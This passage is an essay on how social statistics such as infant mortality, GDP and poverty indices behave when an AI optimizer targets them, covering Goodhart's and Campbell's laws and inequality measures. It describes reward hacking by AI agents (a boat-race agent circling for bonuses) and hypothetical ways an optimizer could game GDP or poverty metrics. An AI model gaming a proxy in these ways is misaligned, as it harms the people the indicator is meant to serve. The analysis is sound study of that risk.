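# Social indicators as targets for AI: what the history of official statistics shows

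## What social indicators are and what changes when one becomes a target

A social indicator is a regularly produced statistic that people use to judge how well a society is doing. Examples include unemployment and crime rates, life expectancy, school enrollment and the average answer to a survey question about life satisfaction. Governments publish these indicators, use them to compare their countries with others and often set goals in terms of them. They are also obvious targets for an artificial intelligence (AI) system built to benefit people, because they are public, have long records and stand for outcomes that most people care about. Whether a system could safely pursue an indicator depends on what the indicator leaves out and how the system uses it.

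### From a death record to a target

The infant mortality rate, for example, begins with a registrar recording a child's death. The rate is a statistic, calculated by dividing the number of children who died before their first birthday in a given year by the number of live births and multiplying by 1,000. It is also an aggregate, meaning one number that sums or averages the situations of many people. Like every aggregate, it leaves out information, so a rate of 4.0 doesn't show whether the deaths fell evenly across a country or mostly in one poor province.

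The statistic becomes a social indicator when people read it as evidence about the whole society. OnCuba News, an online magazine that covers Cuba, writes that infant mortality has had this role for more than a century. The reasoning is that infants die when water is dirty, mothers are hungry and clinics are far away, so a country with few infant deaths has probably got many other things right. Used this way, the rate is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want to know. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* (Cobb and Rixford, 1998) defines an indicator as a set of statistics that can serve as "a proxy or metaphor" for something no one can measure directly.

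A target is a number that someone is told or rewarded to improve. When a health ministry makes a rate a target, the formula stays the same, but the people who fill in the records and the people who decide where the money goes now gain or lose depending on the result.

Cuba's infant mortality rate is much debated. OnCuba News, citing the country's own health yearbook, reports that it fell from 38.7 per 1,000 live births in 1970 to 7.9 in 1996 and 4.0 in 2017 and 2018. Berdine, Geloso and Powell (2018), in *Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity*, point out that physicians there face penalties if they miss targets for health outcomes, which gives them a reason to tamper with the data. They could do so by recording deaths soon after birth as stillbirths, which the rate excludes. If a country has 100,000 live births and 600 infant deaths, its rate is 6.0. If its clinics record 200 of those deaths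 as stillbirths, the rate drops to 4.0 without any child living longer.

This kind of tampering can leave a trace. Deaths late in pregnancy and deaths in the first days of life share many causes, so the ratio between them stays within a certain range. Berdine, Geloso and Powell report between 1.04 and 3.03 late fetal deaths for every early neonatal death in the countries with available data, and a much higher ratio is a reason for suspicion. Gonzalez and Gilleskie (2017) developed a method for adjusting reported rates and concluded that Cuba's true rate was close to twice the official one. They recommend a measure that counts late fetal deaths and infant deaths together, so that reclassifying an infant death as a late fetal death would not lower the total.

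This is a statistical inference, and Cuba's official rule counts a baby who shows any sign of life, even for seconds, as a live birth. Even if the correction also applied to 2018, the rate would be about 8, still only a fifth of the figure for 1970.

### A short history

In the 1830s, people began deliberately using statistics to judge social conditions. Physicians and statisticians in Belgium, France and England used the new census figures to show that epidemics in industrial cities were linked to poverty. Temperance campaigners in the United States calculated how many acres of grain were used to make alcohol, and brewers replied that liquor taxes paid for much of the care of the poor.

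A century later, the aim was still mainly to describe. A committee set up by President Herbert Hoover, with the sociologist William Ogburn as its director of research, produced *Recent Social Trends* (1933), a report of more than 1,500 pages. Ogburn believed such reports should present facts and trends and avoid policy. As Cobb and Rixford remark, the result gave a country in the Great Depression little help in deciding what to do.

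The term "social indicator" originated in the space program. In the 1960s NASA paid for a study of the side effects of its work on American society, and the study's director, Raymond Bauer, found almost no data for assessing them. Bauer's *Social Indicators* (1966) called for statistics that show "where we stand and are going" when measured against a society's own values and goals, so an indicator was no longer only a description. *Social Indicators and Quality of Life Research* (Noll, 2004) places this definition at the start of the field.

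The economist Mancur Olson went further and defined an indicator as a direct measure of welfare. He was the main author of *Toward a Social Report*, which the US health department issued in 1969, on the last day of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, and which the Congressional Research Service called the nation's first official social audit. Under his definition, figures on a population's health are indicators, but the number of doctors is not, because doctors are a means. According to the encyclopedia article *Social Indicators*, a policy can aim at such a number only if society agrees about what needs improving, the meaning of "getting better" is beyond doubt, and it makes sense to add the figures up to the level at which the policy works. Infant mortality easily meets the first condition. It meets the second once everyone counts births in the same way, and the third only for someone who does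 not mind where in the country the deaths occur.

Olson's definition also has a condition, which is that people are better off if the number moves in the right direction "while other things remain equal". A statistician comparing two years can investigate whether other things did remain equal. Someone ordered to move the number has to change other things to do it, and has no reason to change them back if the orders mention only the number.

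The American federal effort did not last. Congress never passed Senator Walter Mondale's bills for a Council of Social Advisers. The government published three volumes of *Social Indicators*, but political pressure had turned them into chartbooks without interpretation. It stopped after the third, in 1981. Cobb and Rixford collect several explanations for the decline, including economic anxiety, a conservative turn in politics and the lack of a common unit, like money in economics, for adding health, safety and schooling together.

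Several European countries kept up their national reports. In 1990 the United Nations introduced the Human Development Index, which works around the lack of a common unit by combining life expectancy, education and income into one score. In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed a panel to propose a short list of indicators that go beyond gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy. The panel's report is *Counting What Counts* (UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026). GDP is still the figure that governments watch most closely (Center for Global Development, *Beyond GDP*, 2026).

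### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two warnings about steering by numbers date from the 1970s, and people often quote them as if they were one.

In the early 1970s central banks began to fight inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each chose the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen, according to his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018). This led him to propose, at a conference in Sydney in 1975, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He has since described this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version, "When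 a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997. It is more sweeping than Goodhart's, which describes only a tendency.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programs, had noticed the problem first. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats the two discoveries as independent, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives Campbell's wording. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He added that the indicator will also be "the more apt" to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it exists to monitor.

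Goodhart's law concerns a relationship between two quantities, which can break down without anyone cheating. Suppose a ministry moves all its spare money into intensive care for newborns. Infant mortality falls and the figure is accurate, but it is now a much weaker indicator of water quality or nutrition, because the ministry has broken the relationship that made it a good proxy. Campbell's law concerns people with something at stake, and it covers damage to both the record and the work. A clinic might corrupt the record by entering infant deaths as stillbirths, or corrupt the care by turning away women with risky pregnancies so that the deaths appear in another clinic's figures. The two laws overlap, since Goodhart notes that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation to claim success.

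A small model helps separate the two kinds of damage. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who fits a prediction formula to data that nobody has manipulated and then publishes it, so the next group of people know how it will score them. In the simplest case, the score gives weight *b* to one quantity, such as a loan applicant's bank balance. Inflating the balance by an amount *a* costs the applicant *ca*²/2, where a higher *c* makes inflating it more expensive. The applicant gains *ba* in score, so the best choice is *a* = *b*/*c*. That raises the score by *b*²/*c* and costs the applicant half as much. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, everyone's score is 4 points too high and everyone has paid 2 to raise it.

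A statistician who knows the costs can foresee this and subtract 4 from every score, which makes the predictions as good as they were on honest data. But the waste remains, because an applicant who stopped inflating would now score 4 points too low, so everyone keeps inflating even though nobody gains from it. In this simple setting, the correction solves Goodhart's problem but leaves a good part of Campbell's. Smaller weights would reduce the waste, but Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who cares only about accuracy will shrink the weights less than would be best for everyone together.

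### Three jobs for a number

How much pressure a number comes under depends on the job it has. Imagine an AI system that plans a country's health budget. Infant mortality could come into its work in any of these ways:

- As the quantity it maximizes (or, for a rate of deaths, minimizes). The system's orders are to bring the rate as low as it can. A fall from 4.0 to 3.9 counts in its favour and so does the next fall, so the search never ends, and anything that the rate omits, such as the care of the old, is there to be spent.
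- As a limit it must respect. The system's orders are to do something else, perhaps to shorten the wait for surgery, while infant mortality stays at or below 4.0. Further reductions earn it nothing. The pressure appears when a plan that is good for waiting times would push the rate over the line.
- As a check by which others judge it. The system has no instructions about infant mortality and no reward for it. People outside look at the rate afterwards, and if waiting times have fallen while more infants have died, they know that something has gone wrong.

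An indicator used as a limit can also act like a target. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who can observe only a metric, not the true goal, and who accepts any state of the world in which the metric reaches some threshold. The threshold is a limit, but they treat it as a source of selection pressure in its own right. If the metric equals the goal plus random error, the states that clear a very high threshold will tend to be ones with a large error. A limit distorts little when it is easy to meet, but it works much like an order to maximize the metric when a system can only just meet it.

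An indicator used only as a check can also become a target. If the operators retrain or replace the system each time the rate looks bad, and keep whichever version makes it look good, they have selected for the rate without writing it into the instructions. Campbell's wording covers this case because it refers to an indicator's use in decisions and does not mention rewards. The operators can't avoid the problem entirely, because a check that never affected a decision would be useless. But they can keep the people who produce the figure independent of the system, and find out what happened when the figure is bad before they adjust anything.

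### A ministry and a machine with the same number

An optimizer is any agent, human or machine, that searches for actions that raise a given number. A ministry is a slow optimizer with few options, which has provided some protection when indicators became targets.

Ministers choose among perhaps a dozen programs, most of which another country has already tried. An AI system can score millions of possible budgets by their predicted infant mortality rate and pick the best. If the predictions contain errors, the top choice among millions is more likely to have ranked first because of an error than the top choice among a dozen. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter more as more power goes into optimizing the proxy, so they consider these effects especially critical for AI.

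A wider search also finds options that no person would have listed. TDWI (2026), a publisher for the data industry, recounts two well-known results. A robot trained to move quickly made itself very tall and fell over, which covered the distance faster than walking. An agent in a simulated boat race drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the course. Both results come from narrow tasks with crude scores, so they are evidence about what search does, not about how a system would run a health service.

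The speed of decisions matters because social statistics are slow. A yearly rate appears after the year has ended, and a ministry that works through annual budgets seldom makes many changes before the next one appears. If a policy has bad side effects, there is time for newspapers to report them and for other statistics to show them. An AI system that revised its spending every day could make hundreds of changes between one annual figure and the next.

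Unlike an AI system, a ministry carries out its plans through doctors, clerks and auditors, who have professional standards and can refuse, complain or talk to a journalist. The Cuban dispute is a reminder that such standards can give way when penalties are heavy, so the difference is one of degree. An AI system also has no career to protect, which removes one of the motives that Goodhart attributes to the authorities. A system trained on human writing may well be able to recite the standards of the medical profession, but whether it follows them when doing so lowers its score depends on how its makers trained it.

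Officials also know what the number is for. The infant mortality rate is infant deaths divided by live births, and poor and sick mothers lose more of their infants than others do. A campaign to discourage those women from having children would therefore lower the rate. Most health officials would understand without being told that the minister didn't mean this, but a system with only the rate to go by would score the campaign as cheap and effective.

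## What gross domestic product counts and what it leaves out

GDP is the value, at market prices, of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. Statisticians need many more rules to calculate GDP than to calculate an infant mortality rate, and anyone who wants it to rise can exploit those rules.

### How statisticians build the figure

GDP counts only final goods and services, to avoid double counting. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells a loaf for $5. Sales come to $8, but GDP rises by only $5, because the price of the loaf already covers the flour and the wheat. Adding up what each business contributed ($1, $1 and $3) gives the same answer, as does adding up the wages, profits, rents and taxes that come out of the $5.

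Economists usually write GDP as a sum of spending:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

Gross domestic product is C + I + G + (X − M), where C is household consumption, I is investment in things such as buildings, machines and software, G is government spending on services such as schools and defense, X is exports and M is imports. Imports are subtracted because the first three terms include foreign goods. A dollar counts the same whoever benefits from it, so a dollar spent on a new warehouse adds as much as a dollar spent on dentistry.

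How much a product counts toward GDP depends on its price. OECD's *Measuring natural resources* contrasts exchange value, the money that changes hands, with welfare value, and national accounts record exchange value. Someone who would have paid $500 for an antibiotic that costs $5 is $495 better off for buying it, but only the $5 goes into GDP.

The System of National Accounts (SNA), the international manual for these statistics, sets a production boundary that determines which activities count as output. According to CISStat's *Production Boundary of the SNA*, the boundary includes everything that people supply to others, plus the goods they make for themselves. It also includes the housing that owner-occupiers provide to themselves, as if they paid themselves rent. It excludes other services that people perform for their own household, but includes the work of paid domestic staff. A family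 that grows its own potatoes therefore adds to GDP, at least in principle, but adds nothing by cooking them.

Most government services have no price, so statisticians value them at the cost of salaries, supplies and wear on buildings and equipment. If a tax office replaces half its clerks with cheap software and answers the same number of letters, its recorded output at current prices falls. Some countries reduce this problem by counting pupils or operations when they adjust for inflation. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect AI to worsen the problem, because it could improve public services without adding to their cost.

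### Kuznets and the wartime accounts

In June 1932, with nearly a quarter of American workers unemployed, the US Senate asked the Department of Commerce for estimates of national income. Nobody in the department knew how to make them, so it borrowed the economist Simon Kuznets from the National Bureau of Economic Research. According to *The Emergence of National Income Accounting as a Tool of Economic Policy* (Fogel et al., 2013), his report outsold the government's statistical yearbook. Kuznets warned in the report that one could scarcely infer a nation's welfare from its income.

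By 1937 Kuznets wanted a different total, one that left out whatever was "dis-service rather than service" from the standpoint of "a more enlightened social philosophy", as quoted in Econlib's *Highlight from Diane Coyle's GDP* (2014). His list of exclusions began with armaments, followed by most advertising, much of finance and the expense of living in crowded cities.

According to the economist Diane Coyle, in a book excerpted by Econlib, Kuznets lost the argument because a president preparing for war wanted to know how much the country could produce in total, and did not want a measure that showed spending on arms as a loss of output. Under Kuznets's definition, the output of a car factory that switched to making bombers would have dropped out of national income even though the factory was working at full capacity.

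War planners soon used the broader total. Robert Nathan, a former student of Kuznets, led a team that estimated in 1940 that the military could take 45% of national output at full employment. In January 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt called for 60,000 planes and 45,000 tanks that year, and for more in 1943. Kuznets, by then chief economist of the War Production Board's planning committee, used national income methods to show that lower goals would yield more weapons, because overambitious ones would leave factories with parts they could not assemble. According to Fogel and colleagues, the armed services eventually accepted the lower goals.

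Kuznets had made good use of a total that included armaments, but he objected to keeping it in peacetime. Kuznets (1946), in *Problems of Interpretation*, puts the scope of the activities included first among the assumptions to check before drawing conclusions from national income. The Commerce Department kept the wartime design, which treated government purchases as final output. Kuznets objected that many of these purchases, such as policing, were costs of keeping society running. Milton Gilbert and colleagues at the department replied in 1948 that the accounts were meant to measure output, not welfare.

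Kuznets's alternative had a serious weakness, because it required statisticians to decide which purchases were disservices. Few people in London in 1940 would have called a fighter plane a disservice. The department's total was easier to agree on and served its intended purpose. The trouble came when people used it to measure welfare. The United Nations' *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter for the newest SNA, notes that people often take growth in GDP as a measure of welfare, but "makes no claim" that this is appropriate.

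### Care, nature, leisure and free services

Marilyn Waring, a former member of New Zealand's parliament, attacked the production boundary in *If Women Counted* (1988). One of her examples was Tendai, a girl in Zimbabwe who got up at four in the morning to fetch water and spent the day cooking, gathering firewood and looking after younger children. The national accounts treated her as unproductive, but counted the work of an American serviceman who sat underground waiting for an order to launch a nuclear missile. Since 1993 the SNA has included carrying water, because water is a good, but it still excludes cooking and child care for one's own family.

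These omissions are large. Britain's Office for National Statistics valued unpaid household work in 2016 at £1.24 trillion, or 63% of GDP. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that household production would have added about 37% to American GDP in 1965 and 23% in 2014. Much of the gap between the countries comes from the method, since the American statisticians price every hour at a housekeeper's wage and the British ones mostly use the cost of buying the service. The fall in the American figure is more informative, because it means that some of the growth the United States recorded over those fifty years was work that had moved out of homes and into businesses.

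The UN chapter defends excluding these services on the grounds that counting them would not necessarily make the accounts more useful for managing the economy, which is their main purpose. Earlier editions of the SNA also argued that if housework were production, nearly every adult would count as employed and measured unemployment would almost disappear. Both arguments are reasonable for a central bank, but they are much weaker for someone choosing a target, who has to worry about what happens to the work that goes uncounted.

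GDP counts natural resources mostly when someone sells them. A country that pumps out its oil records the sales as output and subtracts nothing for the oil that is gone. In *Wasting Assets* (1989), Robert Repetto and colleagues at the World Resources Institute recalculated Indonesia's growth, subtracting the loss of oil, forests and soil. Official growth averaged 7.1% a year from 1971 to 1984, and their corrected figure was 4.0%.

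Pollution can raise GDP. If a factory fouls a river and pays no penalty, GDP includes both the factory's output and what people downstream spend on treating the resulting illnesses. National accountants call such purchases defensive expenditures. The UN chapter gives the example of a harsh winter with an influenza epidemic, when people buy more heating and medicine but feel worse off than the year before. Subtracting the whole cost would also be wrong, because they are still better off with the medicine than without it. In *GDP Is the Wrong Tool for Measuring What Matters*, published in Scientific American, Joseph Stiglitz points out that Americans spend twice as much per person on health care as the French and die younger. Both the sale of addictive opioids and the medical treatment that followed added to American GDP.

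GDP excludes the value of leisure. If everyone works four more hours a week, GDP rises by the value of what they produce, without any deduction for the leisure they lose. In *Is Growth Obsolete?* (1972), William Nordhaus and James Tobin valued Americans' leisure at the wages they could have earned in that time. Their estimate for 1965 was about equal to total measured output.

Free digital services are hard to value because they have no price. Coyle and Poquiz report that in May 2025 ChatGPT had about 15.5 million paying subscribers and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so fewer than one user in 25 paid for it directly. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up a service for a year. The median answer was $17,530 for search engines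 and $322 for social media. This method, which would also give a very high figure for tap water, estimates welfare value, largely from hypothetical choices, and the results should not be added to GDP.

### What the 2025 revision changes

On March 5, 2025, the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA), replacing the 2008 edition (IMF, 2025). *The 2025 SNA and measuring well-being and sustainability* (Harper, 2025) gives 2029–30 as the target date for countries to implement it, so most current GDP figures still follow the 2008 rules.

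The revised System of National Accounts makes its most important change for welfare to net domestic product, which is GDP minus the capital that an economy uses up. The old version subtracted only the wear on buildings and equipment, while the new one also subtracts the depletion of natural resources. The United Nations' *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2023) calls growth in net domestic product, after inflation, the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth", for use alongside GDP.

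Suppose a mine sells ore for $100 million, buys $20 million of fuel and supplies, pays $30 million in wages and wears out $10 million of equipment. It contributes $80 million to GDP and $70 million to the old net measure. The new net measure also subtracts depletion, the value of the ore extracted, which statisticians must estimate. The IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026) presents trial estimates in which IMF staff approximate depletion by the extractive industry's entire net operating surplus. For this mine, that is $40 million, leaving a contribution of $30 million. This approximation probably subtracts too much, because some of the surplus is an ordinary return on the mine's equipment. Even so, someone rewarded for the new measure of net domestic product would have much less reason to empty the mine quickly than someone rewarded for GDP.

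GDP gets broader, mainly in what it counts for businesses. Companies' data and marketing assets now count as investment, and according to a United Nations background paper, these two changes are likely to have a more significant effect on GDP. The manual lists AI systems as a kind of software. It also adds a return on capital to the cost of government services, which raises their recorded value even if the services don't change.

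GDP excludes unpaid household work, such as a parent's care for a child. The SNA recommends a separate account for this work, in money and in hours, but countries don't have to compile one. GDP also leaves out leisure, volunteers' time and most of what ecosystems provide. It now includes the cost of data that companies collect for their own use.

Harper, who managed the update, argues that critics overlook the rest of the accounts, which include measures such as household disposable income. The new edition recommends that countries break household income, consumption and wealth down by tenths of the population. That would help anyone judging how people fare in an economy, but it does not change what happens when GDP alone is the target.

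### Two households and an optimizer

Two families each have small children and a parent at home looking after them. The parents agree to spend the day with each other's children instead, and each family pays the other $30,000 a year.

| Per year, both households together | Each cares for its own | Each pays the other |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of care | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Paid care, counted in GDP | $0 | $60,000 |
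| Unpaid care, valued at the same rate | $60,000 | $0 |
| Net money passing between the families | $0 | $0 |

GDP rises by the total of both payments, $60,000, although the children get no extra care. Correcting for inflation doesn't remove the gain, because the price of child care has not changed and the recorded quantity has risen from zero to 4,000 hours. The gain involves no cheating, since each family has bought a service from another household, which puts the work inside the production boundary.

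Real families have little reason to make this swap, partly because of tax. At a rate of 20%, each would owe $6,000 on its new income and be worse off. But an optimizer with influence over policy could offer each family a $6,000 tax credit, which would cancel the tax and leave them only the trouble of arranging the swap.

An optimizer could find unpaid activities to move into the market using little more than a time-use survey and a list of prices. It could multiply the hours spent on each activity by the market rate, subtract the cost of getting people to pay for it, and start with the largest gain. This would be faster than building a better railway, which might also fail. By the British estimate, moving a tenth of unpaid household work into the market would raise GDP by about 6%, which is several years of ordinary growth for Britain.

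GDP also rises when people who swam in a lake have to pay for a pool because the lake is dirty, when employees work through their weekends, or when a country sells its timber faster than the trees grow back. The optimizer would pass over changes that help people but reduce sales. Coyle and Poquiz call this a "paradox of efficiency" and give the example of a chatbot that sorts patients accurately by urgency. Recorded output may fall because there are fewer transactions, even though patients do as well as before or better.

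Moving unpaid work into the market is sometimes good policy. A nursery lets a parent who wants a job take one, and one trained worker can look after several children. But the nursery fee adds the same amount to GDP whether the parent wanted to go back to work or had no choice, so an optimizer given only GDP could not distinguish the two cases.

Adding unpaid care to the total would cancel the gain from the swap, as the table shows, but it would also give the optimizer new figures to target. Household accounts often value work by the hours it takes, so a family that buys a washing machine is counted as producing less than one that scrubs its clothes by hand. Coyle and Poquiz expect this method to work less well as robots take over chores.

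### Growth in an economy run by AI

GDP growth has so far depended on people, because they do most of the work and buy most of the output. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that American consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and that about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor. It argues that this dependence is a large part of why economies stay roughly in line with what people want. Companies need customers and staff, and customers have money mainly because they work. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, companies will need people less, both as staff and as customers, and GDP can keep rising.

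Suppose output is 100 and workers receive 60. If AI raises output to 500 while labor's share falls to 20%, workers receive 100 and are richer than before, but they direct a much smaller part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If labor's share falls to 10% instead, workers receive 50 and are poorer, even though the economy is five times as large. Dividends or government payments could make up the difference, so people's share of output can be larger than labor's share. In the paper's worst case, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

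When an AI company builds a data center to train its next model, the spending formula counts the cost as investment (I), which can grow for years while household consumption stands still. The 2025 rules add to the effect by counting more of what AI companies spend on software and data as investment. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an eventual economy in which almost all activity serves the operations of AI systems.

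So far this is a forecast, and researchers disagree about how labor's share of income has changed. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as remarkably stable for over a century. Coyle and Poquiz see a significant fall since the 1950s, with more stability in recent decades, and cite research that links AI innovation in a region to a lower labor share there. Neither account shows a collapse, but both cover economies in which people still did nearly all the work.

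In its argument about influence, *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, compares governments that would depend on AI revenue with those that depend on oil and have less need of their citizens. The comparison is too crude. The paper describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway has spent its oil money on its citizens and remained a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil. Still, oil states show that a country can have a high GDP per person while its citizens have very little say in government.

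Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, generalizes the point to an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people are paid for. Ruan argues that output, wages, prices and human flourishing have tended to move together, and that AGI could make them diverge. Ruan would keep GDP as a "partial signal" and judge an economy by what people are able to do and be. The theory is conceptual and has no measurements to support it yet. The efficiency gains that Coyle and Poquiz describe, by contrast, would make GDP understate welfare. GDP could therefore overstate or understate welfare in an AI economy, and its movement alone would not show which.

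Defenders of growth can answer much of this criticism well by pointing out that growth has paid for the health care and schooling that critics want governments to measure instead. A government that collects 15% of an average income of $1,000 has $150 a year per person for clinics, schools and everything else, while one that collects 40% of $50,000 has $20,000. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, in *Wealthier is Healthier* (1996), attributed more than half a million child deaths in developing countries in 1990 alone to poor economic performance in the previous decade. Although GDP omits housework, it is still useful for judging whether a country can afford vaccines.

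The money for those vaccines has mostly come from wages and taxes on people's incomes. In the United States, taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue. If income shifts from workers to the owners of AI systems, the same growth will fund fewer clinics unless governments find another way to raise the money.

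## How averages, thresholds and index weights decide who is helped

A government that can afford vaccines still has to decide which districts get them first. If it picks the districts where vaccines would most improve a statistic, its choice depends on how that statistic combines individual outcomes, and formulas that look similar can lead it to spend the same money on different people.

### Means and inequality-adjusted means

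Mean income, like GDP, gives every dollar the same weight. Suppose a ministry can raise the incomes of 1,000 poor families by $1,000 each, or the income of one rich family by $1.1 million. The poor families would gain $1 million in total, so a ministry that wants the highest average income should choose the rich family. Life expectancy is also a mean, but the distortion is limited because lifespans vary much less than incomes.

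Statisticians can adjust a mean by multiplying it by 1 minus a measure of inequality. The best-known measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It equals the average difference between all pairs of incomes (including each income paired with itself), divided by twice the mean. If two people have incomes of $10,000 and $90,000, their mean income is $50,000 and their Gini coefficient is 0.4, so their adjusted mean is $30,000.

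The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a different measure in 1970. It contains a parameter, ε, for how strongly a society objects to inequality. When ε is 1, the Atkinson index is

A = 1 − g/μ

where μ is the ordinary mean and g is the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of their incomes multiplied together. Here g is $30,000, so A is also 0.4 and the adjusted mean is again $30,000. Setting ε to 0 brings back the ordinary mean of $50,000, and setting it to 2 gives $18,000.

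With ε at 1, the two corrections give the same figure for how well off these people are but lead to different decisions about how to help them. Under the Atkinson correction, an extra dollar counts for more the lower the recipient's income, so a dollar for the poorer person counts nine times as much as a dollar for the richer one. Under the Gini correction, the weight depends only on rank, so for two people the ratio is three to one, even if the richer person has only $11,000. Suppose a tax on the richer person would pay for a program that delivers 20 cents of every dollar to the poorer one. An optimizer using the Atkinson correction would approve the program, because the poorer person has to receive only about 11 cents to offset each dollar taken from the richer one. An optimizer using the Gini correction would reject it, because the poorer person would have to receive about 33 cents.

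Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes a Gini-adjusted index as an annual warning signal to governments about whether AI automation is making people better off. The index is GDP per person multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient and divided by consumer prices, scaled so that 2010 equals 1. Kandasamy finds that the index has lagged behind GDP per person in every G7 country, most of all in the United States.

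Much of that gap arises because the method corrects for inflation twice. The GDP figures are already adjusted for it, and the method then divides them by consumer prices. Kandasamy replies that consumer prices cover different goods from the price index used for GDP, but that would justify correcting only for the difference between the two. In the paper's figures, the American Gini coefficient rose from 0.400 to 0.418, which lowers the index by 3%. Fourteen years of inflation at 2% would lower it by 24% even if nobody's real income had changed.

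### Measures of poverty

A poverty measure ignores everyone above a chosen income, the poverty line. The simplest measure is the headcount ratio, H, which is the share of people with incomes below the line. The poverty gap also reflects how far below the line they are. It adds up the shortfalls of the poor, each as a fraction of the line, and divides by the total population.

In 1984 James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke put these measures into one family:

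P(α) = (1/n) × Σ [(z − y)/z]^α

Here n is the number of people, z is the poverty line, y is a poor person's income, and the sum runs over the poor. When α is 0, every poor person counts as 1 and the formula gives the headcount ratio. When α is 1, it gives the poverty gap. When α is 2, it squares each shortfall, so someone 80% below the line counts 16 times as much as someone 20% below it.

Amartya Sen's *Poverty* (1976) sets out axioms, or conditions that any acceptable measure of poverty must meet. Measured poverty should rise if a poor person loses income (the monotonicity axiom) or gives money to someone richer (the transfer axiom). The headcount ratio fails both, since someone whose income is half the poverty line can lose all of it without changing the ratio.

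Two more axioms fixed the formula. Sen weighted each poor person's shortfall by that person's rank among the poor, so the poorest counts most. Sen also required that if all the poor have the same income, the measure should equal the poverty gap. When the poor are numerous, the result is

S = H × [I + (1 − I) × G]

where I is the average shortfall of the poor as a fraction of the line, and G is the Gini coefficient among the poor alone.

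### Spending 15 in a village of ten

In a hypothetical village of ten people, the poverty line is 100. Five people are above the line, and the other five have incomes of 95, 90, 70, 40 and 20. A planner has 15 to give away.

The cheapest way to reduce the headcount is to give 5 to the person on 95 and 10 to the person on 90. Both reach the line, and the number of poor people falls from five to three. A planner who wants to reduce the squared gap would give all 15 to the person on 20, because each unit reduces that gap in proportion to the recipient's shortfall.

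| Plan | Incomes of the five afterwards | Headcount ratio | Poverty gap | Squared gap | Sen index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 95, 90, 70, 40, 20 | 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.110 | 0.265 |
| Give 5 and 10 to the two richest of the poor | 100, 100, 70, 40, 20 | 0.3 | 0.170 | 0.109 | 0.203 |
| Give 15 to the poorest | 95, 90, 70, 40, 35 | 0.5 | 0.170 | 0.089 | 0.238 |
| Take 15 from the poorest for the two richest of the poor | 100, 100, 70, 40, 5 | 0.3 | 0.185 | 0.135 | 0.228 |

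The poverty gap falls to 0.170 under either way of spending the budget, so it gives the planner no reason to prefer one. An optimizer told to reduce the gap would choose between them on other grounds, such as which household is easiest to reach.

Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, proved that these answers hold generally. For the headcount ratio, and for any α below 1, the best use of a fixed budget is to start with the richest of the poor. For any α above 1, the best use is to raise the incomes of the poorest to a common level. When α equals 1, every plan that gives money only to the poor and lifts nobody above the poverty line does equally well.

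The Sen index gives no fixed rule for whom to help. In one of Bourguignon and Fields' examples, the poverty line is $20 and ten people are poor: one has $0.10, eight have $10 and one has $19.90. Under the index, the best use of $10.10 is to give the person with $19.90 the ten cents needed to reach the line and give the other $10 to the poorest. In the village above, the same plan does best on the Sen index as on the headcount ratio, even though Sen designed his index to give most weight to the poorest. Bourguignon and Fields trace this to the axiom that equates the measure with the poverty gap when all the poor have the same income. That axiom makes the index fall by a definite amount whenever someone crosses the line, however small the increase in their income.

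Judging policymakers by the headcount ratio can also leave money unspent. In an example from *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank textbook, the poverty line is $1,100 and a policymaker has $1,000 to spend. Lifting the two richest of the four poor people out of poverty costs $400. The remaining $600 is not enough to lift either of the others out, so the textbook notes that the policymaker would have no incentive to spend it.

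Sometimes it is right to reward crossing a threshold. A course of antibiotics may work only if the patient finishes it, so a clinic with one full course should not divide it among ten patients. Adam Smith observed that a laborer of his day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, and giving him half the price of a shirt would not remove that shame. But an official poverty line rarely marks such a point. If the line is 100, a family with an income of 99 lives much like a family with 101, and counting the move from one to the other as an escape from poverty mainly affects whom a program chooses to help. A pass mark in a school test gives teachers a similar reason to concentrate on pupils just below it.

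### When the optimizer can also take

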